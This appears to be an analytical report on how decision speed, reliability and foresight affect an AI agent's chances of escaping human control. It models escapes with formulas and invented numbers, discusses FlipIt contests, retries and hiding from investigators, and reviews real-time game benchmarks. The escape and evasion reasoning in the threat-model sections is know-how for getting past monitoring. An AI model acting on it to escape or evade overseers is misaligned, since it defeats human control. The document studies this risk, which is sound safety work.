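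An agent with extra thinking time can use it to look further ahead as well as to replan, as a chess player could if she had 40 minutes for every minute her opponent had. Speed and planning horizon are therefore partly interchangeable for an agent that uses the time well. But more thinking can't replace observations the agent hasn't made. For example, an agent that has worked out all it can from a company's logs still doesn't know whether the engineer on call has gone back to sleep. Speed also doesn't help an agent that keeps repeating the same faulty reasoning, because it will just reach the same wrong answer sooner.

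This argument also tends to leave out the software that helps people. If the engineers' defensive software ran on the same hardware as the agent, it could do just as much computation in the same time. The engineers would still be slow, but the agent's advantage would depend on how often the software had to wait for their decisions.

### Fewer days, but just as many steps

Because a faster agent finishes the same undertaking in fewer days, it needs less patience, as Carlsmith's condition implies, and people have less time to respond. How much time the agent saves depends on how much of the undertaking consists of its own work:

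$$T = nc + W$$

Here $T$ is the total time, $n$ is the number of actions, $c$ is the length of the agent's decision cycle, and $W$ is the time it spends waiting for things it can't hurry. The formula assumes the agent can't do any of its remaining work while it waits.

Suppose an escape takes the same 2,000 actions as before, plus five days of waiting. It lasts about 33 days if each cycle takes 20 minutes, but less than six if each takes 30 seconds. That difference could well decide whether investigators find the agent in time. Making the agent another hundred times faster would cut its own work from 17 hours to ten minutes, but the escape would still last just over five days.

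However, speed doesn't reduce the number of actions a plan requires. Suppose an agent typically loses track of its objective after 500 actions. This happens after about a week with a 20-minute cycle and after about four hours with a 30-second cycle, but in both cases the agent is only a quarter of the way through the plan. A faster agent can manage with a shorter horizon in days, but it must stay coherent over the same number of actions unless it can find a plan with fewer steps.

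If its plan is short enough, a fast agent may escape before its human opponents have had time to adapt. If the engineers take three hours to respond, an agent that never has to wait can complete 360 actions before they stop it. If the plan includes a two-hour wait for someone to approve an account, the agent can complete only 120.

### What an agent has to wait for

Yi Hein (2026), in *On Time Complexity in Technological Revolutions*, expects physical tasks to set the limit on how fast AI agents can work. Commenters on Critch's post made the same objection in more detail. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than a human pilot can't make a drone fly 100 times faster, since that would take at least 10,000 times the energy. An AI that needs people to do things must also wait for them to read, think and reply.

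Other commenters answered that a fast AI could talk to thousands of people at once while giving each its full attention. It could earn money by doing many jobs, set up companies and hire people for physical work. This would get more done, but it doesn't always shorten any one wait. An agent that applies to 20 cloud providers is more likely to get a quick approval than one that applies to a single provider. But if all 20 check new customers by hand during office hours, an agent that applies at night still has to wait until morning, and 20 companies have a chance to notice something odd.

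Another reply was that AIs able to avoid relying on people would outcompete those that don't. The agent at the software company avoids this reliance when it uses an existing cloud account instead of applying for a new one. But fast routes like this often depend on something that belongs to somebody else. The company gets the bill for the servers and can close the account. To get an account that nobody will reclaim, the agent may have to go through the slow application process it avoided.

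The engineers can keep working while the agent waits. If they worked in shifts through the five days of waiting in the example, they would get 360 decision cycles, as many as the agent got in the first three hours. The agent could use some of this time to prepare for their next move, but it couldn't stop them from using the time too. Waiting therefore helps people most when they already know something is wrong. If nobody has noticed, five days may pass without anyone looking at the logs.

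Speed also helps an agent escape more than it helps it stay free. Working faster shortens the escape, but the agent must still stay hidden for as long as people keep looking for it. If investigators search for six months, an agent with a 30-second cycle must get through more than 500,000 cycles without giving itself away, unless it spends most of them doing nothing. It could avoid the need to hide by spreading so widely that losing most of its copies made little difference.

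## Where the two views part, and a worked model of the race

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions about what the agent is trying to do and the people trying to stop it. Depending on the answers, someone who accepts the arguments on both sides could favour speed in one case and coherence in another.

1. Does each hour put the agent at risk, or each action? If engineers notice intruders when they happen to look at the logs, working faster makes the agent safer. If any action might trip an alarm, finishing sooner helps much less, because the agent still takes the same actions. Well-funded human intruders tend to work slowly to avoid detection, as van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) note in *FlipIt*. They would have little reason to do so if only the hours mattered.
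2. Is the undertaking short or long? Copying a program to one outside server might take a few hundred actions. Paying for the server and moving on whenever somebody closes the account could take thousands.
3. Do people learn from each attempt, or only as time passes? The engineers might block a route as soon as the agent has tried it. If they need a week to block it, the agent can use it all week.
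4. Can the agent retry a failed step? It can run a mistyped command again, but it can't take back an email that has alerted the security team.

### A model of the race

The model below is original to this report and uses invented numbers. It illustrates how the quantities interact but does not estimate how likely an escape is.

Suppose an escape takes $N$ steps, each lasting one decision cycle of $\tau$ hours, for a total of $T = N\tau$ hours. At each step, the agent has a probability $q$ of making an error that ends the escape. People notice the agent at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and each step also has a probability $d$ of alerting them. Once they notice the agent, they stop it after a response delay of $R$ hours.

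If $T$ is no longer than $R$, people can't stop the agent in time even if they notice its first step. Its chance of success is then just its chance of avoiding a fatal error:

$$P = (1-q)^N$$

If $T$ is longer than $R$, the agent must also go unnoticed for the first $T-R$ hours. After that, noticing it comes too late.

$$P = (1-q)^N \times e^{-\lambda(T-R)} \times (1-d)^{(T-R)/\tau}$$

Take an escape of 200 steps at six minutes each, or 20 hours. The agent makes a fatal error on one step in 200 ($q = 0.005$), and one step in 500 alerts people ($d = 0.002$). People also have about a 5% chance each hour of noticing for some other reason ($\lambda = 0.05$), and they need four hours to respond. The agent must therefore stay unnoticed for 16 hours, or 160 steps:

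$$P = 0.995^{200} \times e^{-0.8} \times 0.998^{160} \approx 0.37 \times 0.45 \times 0.73 \approx 12\%$$

An agent ten times as fast finishes in two hours, and its chance of success rises to about 37%. An agent five times as fast has the same chance, because it finishes in four hours, just as the response arrives, and any further speed does not raise it. An agent that keeps the original speed but makes a tenth as many fatal errors has a chance of about 30%.

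Speed helps more here only because of the numbers chosen. If people's hourly chance of noticing were 2% instead of 5%, the agent's initial chance of success would be about 19%. Making it ten times faster would still raise that to 37%, but cutting its errors to a tenth would raise it to 48%. Speed is therefore the better improvement only when people are a greater danger to the agent than its own errors.

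### Longer undertakings need both

With 5,000 steps, the original agent would need 500 hours, or about three weeks. Its chance of completing them all without a fatal error is about one in 77 billion, so working faster would not help. To have even a 50% chance with nobody trying to stop it, the agent would need a fatal error rate of at most about one in 7,200 steps.

Reliability isn't enough either, as these results show:

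| Steps | Original agent | Ten times as fast | A tenth of the errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12% | 37% | 30% | 90% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 0.15% | 0.07% | 14% |
| 5,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

At 1,000 steps, either improvement alone leaves the agent with almost no chance, but the two together give it one chance in seven. At 5,000 steps, even both together aren't enough, because people have too much time to notice. To finish before people respond, the more reliable agent would have to complete each step in under three seconds, and it would then succeed about 8% of the time. The model therefore supports the view that a long escape needs coherence, but not that coherence makes speed unnecessary.

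Looking further ahead helps the agent find a shorter plan. If the original agent found a plan with 100 steps instead of 200, its chance of success would rise from 12% to about 40%, slightly more than it would gain from ten times the speed. With fewer steps, the agent has fewer opportunities to make a mistake or be noticed. But this helps only if a shorter plan exists and the agent can tell in advance that it will work.

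In this model, the benefit of speed also depends on whether the risk of being noticed comes from hours or actions. At six minutes a step, 1,000 steps take 100 hours, and the agent must stay unnoticed for 96 hours and 960 steps. Working ten times faster cuts this to six hours but still leaves 600 steps, so most of the danger remains if alarms respond to actions.

Working faster may also make each action easier to notice. Doubling the original agent's speed would raise its chance of success from 12% to 21%, but if it also made each step more than about 3.4 times as likely to alert people, the agent would do better to stay slow. An agent fast enough to finish within the response delay wouldn't face this trade-off, because people couldn't respond in time even if they noticed.

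### Protection time against response time

Security specialists have long treated defence as a race of this kind. The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, put forward a rule that compares three times:

$$P_t > D_t + R_t$$

Here $P_t$ is how long the protection delays an attacker, $D_t$ is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and $R_t$ is how long the defender takes to react. The defender is safe if the inequality holds. Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection. If the alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, the thieves have 121 seconds, and the owner has to work out how much they can steal in that time.

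He assumes that nobody knows how long a network's defences will hold, so he sets protection time to zero there too. Even if a system detects an intrusion in ten seconds, it may take two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a computer and two to fix the problem, which gives the intruder nine minutes and ten seconds.

In the model, $T$ corresponds to protection time and $R$ is the reaction time. Detection time varies by chance, so the result is a probability rather than a yes or no. The original agent would be detected after about 14 hours on average, if it kept going that long. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) found an average detection time of 198 days in 150 publicly reported incidents, though most reports gave no exact figure. People who took that long to detect the agent would hardly ever stop a 20-hour escape, and the agent's main problem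 would be its own errors.

Better detection does not help when people react too slowly. Against the agent that finishes in two hours, an alarm on every step would leave its chance at 37%, because people would still need four hours to respond. Farhang and Grossklags describe a real case from 2014, when an airline co-pilot hijacked his own flight and told ground control about it. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning, and the Swiss Air Force could not escort it because the air force did not operate before eight.

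If the engineers cut their response delay from four hours to one, the fast agent's chance falls from 37% to 29%. If each step is also ten times as likely to alert them, the chance falls to about 5%. Detection helps the engineers much more when they can act on it in time.

The outcome depends on how much work the agent still has to do when people notice it. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* applies the same principle to buildings. It recommends that the total delay to an intruder equal the guards' response time, counting only from the first detection, so a wall the intruder has already climbed doesn't count. If the engineers notice the original agent with 50 steps left, they can stop it because it still needs five hours, whereas the fast agent would need only 30 minutes.

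### Whether failure is equally likely at every step

The model assumes that a fatal error is as likely at the last step as at the first. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar rule for METR's results. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. Like a radioactive atom, it then has a half-life, which equals its 50% task horizon $h$:

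$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that a human completes in time $t$. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The agent in the model has a half-life of about 138 steps, and 5,000 steps is 36 half-lives.

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. This would suggest that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. His curve fits the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% task horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The ratios Kwa and colleagues found were smaller, which suggests that the rule is only approximate, because success falls sooner on short tasks than it predicts.

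People don't follow the rule closely either. Those in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant, they would have had about a 6% chance of success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been good at fixing mistakes. As Ord pointed out, the most capable people may also have accounted for most of the successes on long tasks.

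In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his hypothesis was probably wrong. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the risk can change during a task:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The number $s$ sets the timescale. The risk is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

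This would make a large difference to long escapes. Suppose the agent in the model still has a 50% chance of completing 138 steps but has a $k$ of 0.6, and that each step corresponds to the same amount of human work. Its chance of completing 5,000 steps without a fatal error rises from one in 77 billion to about one in 400. With the human value of $k$, it would be about 7%. But Ord stresses that METR's data provide very little evidence about tasks far from the 50% horizon, and these calculations depend on such tasks.

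*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that even a well-measured curve couldn't establish that the risk falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 2%. The average risk is 1.05% at the start, but 0.14% among the runs still going after 200 steps. The average falls because the agent has already failed most of the dangerous tasks, while the risk within each task stays the same.

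If the risk really falls, an agent that survives the first day of an escape has probably learned something that will help it on the second. If tasks merely differ in difficulty, it survived because this company's network was easy, and it may fare no better when it has to move to another one.

Zhao uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, completing the same task twice should be as hard as completing one task of the same kind twice as long. If the risk rises, the longer task should be harder. In older METR data, the results pointed to a rising risk for all five of the most capable models. In newer data, they did so for three of the five models Zhao could test in the same way. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, the results were not clear for any of the ten leading models.

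The method also relies on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as task difficulty not varying systematically with task length. Tasks might become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people, which would look like a rising risk. The results give more reason to doubt that the risk falls than to believe that it rises.

Experiments that count individual steps avoid some of these problems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they could fail only in carrying out the plan. The models became less accurate as they went on, partly because their earlier mistakes, which stayed in the context, made further ones more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

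Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a similar decline in nine older models on artificial tasks. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. On a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded at four steps, but its success rate was 67% at eight and 27% at 16. If the risk of failure per step were constant, a 67% success rate at eight steps would imply about 82% at four and 45% at 16. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 runs.

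Mittal also tried giving the models a shortened history and a record of the current state, and their performance declined faster. This is some evidence that good notes can't replace a long memory, although better notes or newer models might do better.

### A contest in which either side can take control back

In the model, the race ends when the agent escapes or people stop it, but in the game FlipIt, control can go back and forth indefinitely. Van Dijk and colleagues designed FlipIt to study long computer intrusions. Two players compete for one resource, such as a password, and whoever moved last controls it. Each move lowers that player's score, and neither player can see who is in control without moving.

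If both play at regular intervals from a random starting time, the result depends only on their relative speed. Each time the slower player takes control, the faster player takes it back after half of the faster player's own interval, on average. The slower player's share of the time is therefore:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{2 \times \text{speed ratio}}$$

At equal speed, each side controls the account half the time. At the software company's speed ratio of 40, the engineers would hold it for an average of 15 seconds in every 20 minutes, or about 1% of the time.

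That exaggerates the agent's advantage, because a single move in FlipIt takes the resource, while retaking an account might require 100 of the agent's decision cycles, or 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. If the engineers can reset the password every 20 minutes, they move more often than the agent, even though it thinks much faster, and it controls the account only 20% of the time.

The cost of moving matters as much as speed. Suppose each break-in costs an attacker as much as ten hours of control is worth. If the defender resets the password more often than every 20 hours, each break-in will give the attacker less than ten hours of control on average, which is worth less than it cost. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to make resets cheap and frequent, for example by running servers as virtual machines that are easy to replace with clean copies. This is worthwhile only if the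 defender's moves cost much less than the attacker's. An agent that can break in at almost no cost would be very hard to drive out this way.

Foresight helps when the other side is predictable. If the engineers reset a password every Monday at nine, an attacker who knows this can steal it at one minute past and keep it all week. Van Dijk and colleagues show that defenders can remove this advantage by randomizing the intervals so that the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one. The attacker still benefits from speed, but its best reply is then to move at regular intervals, whatever it learns about past resets.

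FlipIt suits a fight between an agent and engineers over a company's account better than it suits an agent that has already left for servers people can't reach, because people then have no move that takes back control. FlipIt also doesn't model fixing the weakness that let the attacker in, so a defender who takes back a password never makes it harder to steal again.

### Repeated attempts

An agent with a small chance of escaping may get many chances. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and a failure leaves the agent, or another copy of it, free to try again. If people learn nothing, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is:

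$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

Now suppose people learn from each failure, so that each attempt is four-fifths as likely to succeed as the one before. The second attempt has a 4% chance of success and the third 3.2%. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 20%, and further attempts can't raise it above about 22%.

The result is different if people learn at a fixed daily rate. Suppose each attempt's chance of success falls by a fifth each day, however many attempts the agent makes. One attempt a day still gives the agent at most a 22% chance of ever succeeding, but ten a day give it about 92%. Speed is then extremely valuable, even though it doesn't improve any single attempt. It loses that value if the engineers can shut a route automatically after its first use.

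These figures also assume that the attempts are independent, but METR's repeated runs suggest that they often aren't. Zhao reports an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that an agent's runs on a given task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. If half of all networks are impossible for the agent to escape and the rest give it a 10% chance per attempt, the average chance is still 5%. But at least one of 50 attempts on a single network will succeed only about half the time, because more attempts don't help on the impossible ones. The agent would do better to try many different networks.

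### What the model leaves out

The model treats people's behaviour as fixed during each attempt. In practice, engineers who have seen one odd event would probably look more closely at the next, and a second alert might bring a faster response. The agent might also notice their suspicion and stop for a while. Response delays also vary. An average of four hours could include delays of ten minutes on a weekday afternoon and a whole night at the weekend.

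The model also leaves out waiting. Suppose the agent that works ten times as fast finishes its 200 steps in two hours but then must wait ten hours for a provider to open an account. Its chance of success falls from 37% to about 16%, not much better than the slow agent's 12% without a wait.

The model counts an error as either fatal or harmless, so $q$ depends on both how often the agent errs and how well it recovers. An agent that errs on one step in 20 but repairs nine errors in ten has the same $q$ as one that errs on one step in 200 and never recovers. The first agent would need about nine extra steps for repairs during the escape. If it learned to repair 99 errors in 100, it would make a tenth as many fatal errors while still erring on one step in 20.

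Speed may also reduce reliability, because an agent that shortens its decision cycle by thinking less before each action may choose worse actions. If working ten times as fast doubled its rate of fatal errors, its chance of escaping in 200 steps would be about 13%, and the extra speed would have gained it almost nothing.

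## Experiments in which the world keeps moving while the agent thinks

Since 2025, researchers have measured what an agent gains and loses by thinking less before it acts. They use computer games and simulated trading that continue while a language model thinks. None of these experiments involves an escape or a human opponent, but they show when speed makes up for poor judgement, and whether combining a fast model with a slow one can give an agent both speed and good judgement.

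### Too late or too hasty

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported an early result with small models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models usually make better choices but take longer. The researchers could also speed up a model by storing some of its parameters less precisely, but doing this too much makes its answers worse.

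In the fighting game *Street Fighter*, the best performer was a 3-billion-parameter model that answered in about 200 milliseconds. A larger model that took 350 milliseconds and a smaller one that took 140 both did worse. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so answering faster than that brought no benefit. When compressed to answer in 200 milliseconds, the 3-billion-parameter model won 80% of matches against its own uncompressed version, but when compressed further to answer in 178, it won only 12.5%.

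In the trading simulation, by contrast, the largest model did best. Compression cut its response time from 1.3 seconds to 0.7 and raised its return for the day from 17% to 27%. Models half its size answered in under 0.4 seconds but lost money because they made bad trades. The simulation covered two shares on a single day and gave faster traders better prices by design, so the returns don't show how the models would perform in real markets. Still, the best speed clearly differed between the two contests, even for models from the same family.

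Wen and colleagues compared two kinds of agent in their three games. The *reactive agent* used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose a new action at every step. The *planning agent* used DeepSeek-R1, reasoned for as many steps as it needed, and then carried out a sequence of actions. They measured time in tokens generated, so that the results wouldn't depend on the hardware, and ran each agent 32 times per setting. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved in that game.

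With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones. In one game of Snake, it went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent foresaw that trap, but the snake kept moving while the agent thought, and it hit a wall following a plan made for a position it had already left. At medium difficulty, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 with 4,000.

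Simple remedies didn't help much. When the researchers cut off R1's reasoning at the end of each step, it scored 0.01, mostly because it hadn't yet chosen an action. They also had R1 write a short program to choose the moves. This worked well in the traffic game, where a standard search method finds the best route, but poorly in the other two games.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, tested much newer models with time measured in seconds. Their RealtimeBench has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, and keeps 60 of them for final testing. A model reads a text description of the game and picks a legal action. Its previous command stays in force until it answers, so Mario keeps running towards the enemy while the model decides whether to jump. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target.

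Pan and colleagues ran the same tests with the games paused during each response and with the games running. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds to respond. Jev, a *decision model* that scores a list of options instead of writing an answer, took about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types of game, with an average score of 44, compared with 28 for Jev. With the games running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. In the snake game, the snake typically moved 21 times before GPT-6.1-sol answered, and the snake ate about one piece of food in ten games.

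Jev also lost about half its score when the games kept running while it thought. Answering faster than Jev didn't guarantee a better result. The fastest model answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.42, while the two best models, which scored 16.34 and 16.62, were both slower than Jev. Among models that answered within a second, the quality of their choices seems to have mattered more than differences in speed.

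### Pairing a fast actor with a slow planner

Wen and colleagues also built an agent called AgileThinker, which runs both of their models at once. R1 reasons continuously about a longer plan. Near the end of each step, V3 reads the current game state and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses a move. R1's reasoning may be several steps out of date, but a warning that a piece of food leads to a dead end is often still useful.

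The table gives average scores at medium difficulty. The times are based on 0.047 seconds per token, the speed Wen and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's own service.

| Tokens per step | Approximate time | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

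In hard games with 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker scored 0.50, more than three times the reactive agent's score. It kept most of its advantage when its two models had to share limited computation, so the extra computation doesn't explain the result. It also scored higher in a real-time test with a step every six minutes.

The combination didn't always win. In Snake, the planning agent did better alone when given 32,000 tokens per step. The researchers repeated the experiment with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 in hard games, where the fast mode alone averaged 0.42 and the combination 0.39 with 4,000 tokens per step. A slow planner may add little when it has no time to reach a useful conclusion, or when the fast model is already fairly good.

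Pan and colleagues instead let the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, think between games. It studied Jev's failures, returned to saved positions in paused games to try other moves, and wrote short instructions for Jev to follow. Jev tried out drafts at full speed, and the researchers kept a new set of instructions only if it raised Jev's score on separate validation tasks. After two rounds, and without Jev having to consult the slower model during play, its average on the final test had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game.

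Some of the instructions express foresight as a rule that takes no time to apply. In Snake, for example, Jev learned to check the turn after the next one and keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end.

When GPT-6.1-sol wrote advice using only the records of Jev's failures, one round left Jev's score at 13.08, slightly worse than before. Adding either GPT-6.1-sol's practice or Jev's trials alone changed the score little, but adding both raised it to 19.35. The amount of practice differed between these versions, so the comparison is rough. The final instructions also raised the average scores of three other models, although about four-fifths of the largest gain came from a single type of game.

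An agent trying to escape would find it harder to practise this way, because a real network has no saved positions. It might practise on a copy of widely used software, but that wouldn't teach it how particular engineers respond. Pan and colleagues also warn that a fast model could carry out a harmful instruction many times before anyone intervened.

### Saving up for a second base

In *JEV-Star*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar pairing in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather minerals, build bases and raise armies without taking turns. Jev chose at most one command a second from a list of those it had the resources to carry out. Playing alone against the game's built-in opponent at level 2, it had not won by the 20-minute limit.

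Jev trained 68 workers but never opened a second base, which costs 400 minerals. It kept buying cheaper things and never had more than 335 minerals in any recorded observation, so a new base never appeared on its list of options. It also called off attacks five times, ordering a retreat within two seconds of ordering its army forward.

The researchers then added GPT-6 Astra as a planner. It took about 28 seconds to write each plan and produced roughly one a minute, while Jev made about 46 decisions per plan. The combined system won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, the highest at which the built-in opponent doesn't cheat. In one of these, an early plan called for a second base. The surrounding software held back less important spending until 400 minerals had accumulated, and Jev then ordered the base in 0.39 seconds. The system also played a game at level 8,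 where the opponent can see more than the rules normally allow, and lost.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the planner, because Ma and colleagues also improved the descriptions of Jev's options and how the software carried out its commands, and they didn't run the improved system with the planner switched off. They played only one game with Jev alone, at a different level from the others. All the games used the same map and the same two sides. The built-in opponent follows a script, so it wouldn't prepare for an attack that had beaten it in an earlier game.

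The software also did part of the planner's job by enforcing the spending limits and making the army keep to an attack for a minimum time. A programmer who had watched the first game might have solved both problems with two fixed rules and no planner. Ordinary software can apparently keep an agent to a plan that its fast component would abandon, which matters for the argument about coherence.

A plan didn't make up for poor moment-to-moment decisions either. In 105 small battles per system, the combined system destroyed an average of 38% of enemy units, compared with 16% or 17% for Jev alone, but it won only seven battles to Jev's three. The game waited for each decision in these battles, so slow responses can't explain the losses. Jev often kept its units attacking while their weapons recharged and enemies closed in, instead of moving them away.

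### Training an agent to know when to stop thinking

Schneider and colleagues trained a single model, Qwen3-4B, to choose for itself how much to reason for each action in Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger. When the work is split between two models, someone usually has to decide this in advance. The model earned rewards in games that kept running while it reasoned, with new observations appearing in the middle of its reasoning. Training began with plenty of time per step and gradually reduced it.

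They added these components one at a time in Snake. With 50 tokens per step, a model trained on paused games scored 0.02 out of 1. Training on running games raised this to 0.55, showing the model new observations while it reasoned raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the speed raised it to 0.85. At a slower 200 tokens per step, the new observations made a much bigger difference, raising the score from 0.56 to 0.94, and the gradual increase in speed added nothing.

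The researchers also sorted failures by cause in a Frogger task that the models hadn't trained on, in which the frog must cross the road and return. With 50 tokens per step, the model trained on paused games lost every time because it was still thinking when a car arrived. A second model, which had to answer before each step ended, never lost through delay but lost 76% of its games through bad moves. The model with the full training won 69% of its games, losing 19% through delay and 12% through bad moves.

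Schneider and colleagues trained a reactive model to output actions without any reasoning. It was never late, but the fully trained model beat it by an average of 33% on the tasks used in training. On unfamiliar tasks, the reactive model's reward fell by 28%, while none of the reasoning models' rewards fell by more than 10%. Reflexes learned in one setting seem to transfer badly to another, which would be a serious weakness in an agent facing people who keep changing the situation.

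AgileThinker did badly in these tests too, averaging 18% on unfamiliar tasks. This counts against the idea that an agent can simply divide speed and foresight between two components. But the test was severe, because Schneider and colleagues built this version from a small model trained on paused games, and even the longest time they allowed per step, 400 tokens, was a tenth of the shortest that Wen and colleagues had used. That left the planning component very little time to produce anything useful.

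Training might therefore work better than pairing when time is very short, although the evidence is limited to one small model in two simple games. The training method also requires control over how fast the environment runs. Nobody can slow down a company's real engineers while an agent learns to keep up, so the agent would have to practise against simulated ones.

### Speed to stay in the contest, foresight to win it

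Across these studies, an agent had to be fast enough to act before the situation changed. Better reasoning barely helped agents that were too slow, as GPT-6.1-sol's live scores show, but extra speed soon stopped helping once an agent was fast enough. The fighting game couldn't use more than five actions a second, and in StarCraft II, Jev chose to wait in 78% of its decisions when it played alone. It had plenty of opportunities to act and lacked a reason to save its minerals.

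How well the agent did then depended on its foresight. This didn't have to come from the component that acted, and it could arrive late if it concerned something that changed slowly. A plan to open a second base is still good after 28 seconds, by which time a decision to jump is useless. For the agent with the stolen password, a slow model could work out which cloud provider to use while a fast one responded to the engineers closing accounts. The two would still have to be coordinated, because a fast component that reacts to every alert could undo the slow one's work, as Jev did when it called off its own attacks.

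The StarCraft II games, however, lasted at most 20 minutes, and the plans looked only a few minutes ahead. The results support the claim that a purely reactive agent is weak even in a short contest, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an agent can stay coherent for weeks.

### How fast the opponent moves

The most important difference between these experiments and an escape is the speed of the other side. RealtimeBench's snake moves every two-thirds of a second, so GPT-6.1-sol, which takes 19 seconds to answer, is far too slow. The same model would be much faster than the engineers at the software company, who take 20 minutes over each decision cycle. If it never had to wait for a server, it could respond 63 times in one cycle and about 570 times in the three hours the engineers need to stop it.

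The paused games are therefore a better guide to that contest than the running ones, and GPT-6.1-sol won most of the paused games. Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. At the speed they measured, an agent can generate about 25,000 tokens in 20 minutes. That falls between the two most generous settings in the table, where the planning agent scored 0.77 and 0.92 and the reactive agent scored 0.39. Against people who respond this slowly, an agent might do better to spend its extra time thinking than to act more often.

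The agent can still be too slow on a human timescale. When the game changed every three to six minutes, R1 reasoned for so long that its plans were out of date by the time it finished. The engineers would change things that often if AI assistants cut the engineers' decision cycle to a few minutes. A newer model might cope, since GPT-6.1-sol could respond six times even in a two-minute cycle. A model's response speed is therefore a poor warning sign unless one also knows how fast its opponents can act.

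In the games, delay harms the agent only because its information goes out of date, which would matter little to an agent that already responds 63 times per human cycle. Being slow also gives people extra hours in which they might notice the agent, but the experiments don't measure this because nobody in the games is searching for the agent.

These experiments also leave out opponents who learn. Even in *Street Fighter*, where the opponents are language models that respond to the agent's moves, the set-up gives them no way to prepare differently for the next match. People can, and their matches against fast game-playing programs show how much it helps.

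## How people have adapted to fast machine opponents

For years, people beat StarCraft programs that acted far faster than they did. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), no program before AlphaStar had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. The most successful of these earlier programs could view the whole map at once and issue tens of thousands of actions a minute, while professionals issue a few hundred. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) adds that professionals found it easy to beat such systems by inventing ways to provoke mistakes.

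This is good evidence that speed can't make up for bad strategy. But most of those programs relied partly on rules that people had written, and they weren't good players apart from their speed. Programs that learned from huge numbers of practice games were much harder to beat. Their developers limited them to roughly human speed, so the contests below show how people adapt to a skilled opponent, but not to one that is also dozens of times faster.

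### Three days to break OpenAI Five

In August 2017, OpenAI tested a bot that played a one-on-one version of Dota 2, a video game normally played by two teams of five. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a professional called Pajkatt won a game against the bot by buying an unusual item early. OpenAI added the item to the bot's practice games, and three days after that loss the bot beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player, by six games to none.

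Visitors to the same tournament played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found three kinds of trick that beat it, even though Sumail called it unbeatable. In one, they lured dozens of the game's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell. One of OpenAI's testers also learned a strategy by playing against the bot and surprised a leading professional with it.

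OpenAI Five, which played the team version, had only a small speed advantage. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) put its average reaction time at 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical human reaction to a visual cue. The game would have let it act on every frame, or every 33 milliseconds, but OpenAI let it act only on every fourth frame, partly to keep it close to human speed.

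Professionals could still beat OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 bot, in the summer of 2018. Team Secret lost the first game of a private match in 17 minutes, then won the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. Berner and colleagues say that early versions of the bot relied on large group fights and couldn't recover if the other team avoided them. Team Secret may have worked this out after one game, though three games aren't enough to be sure. Later that summer, the bot lost two games to top players, in 46 and 52 minutes. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the bot had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

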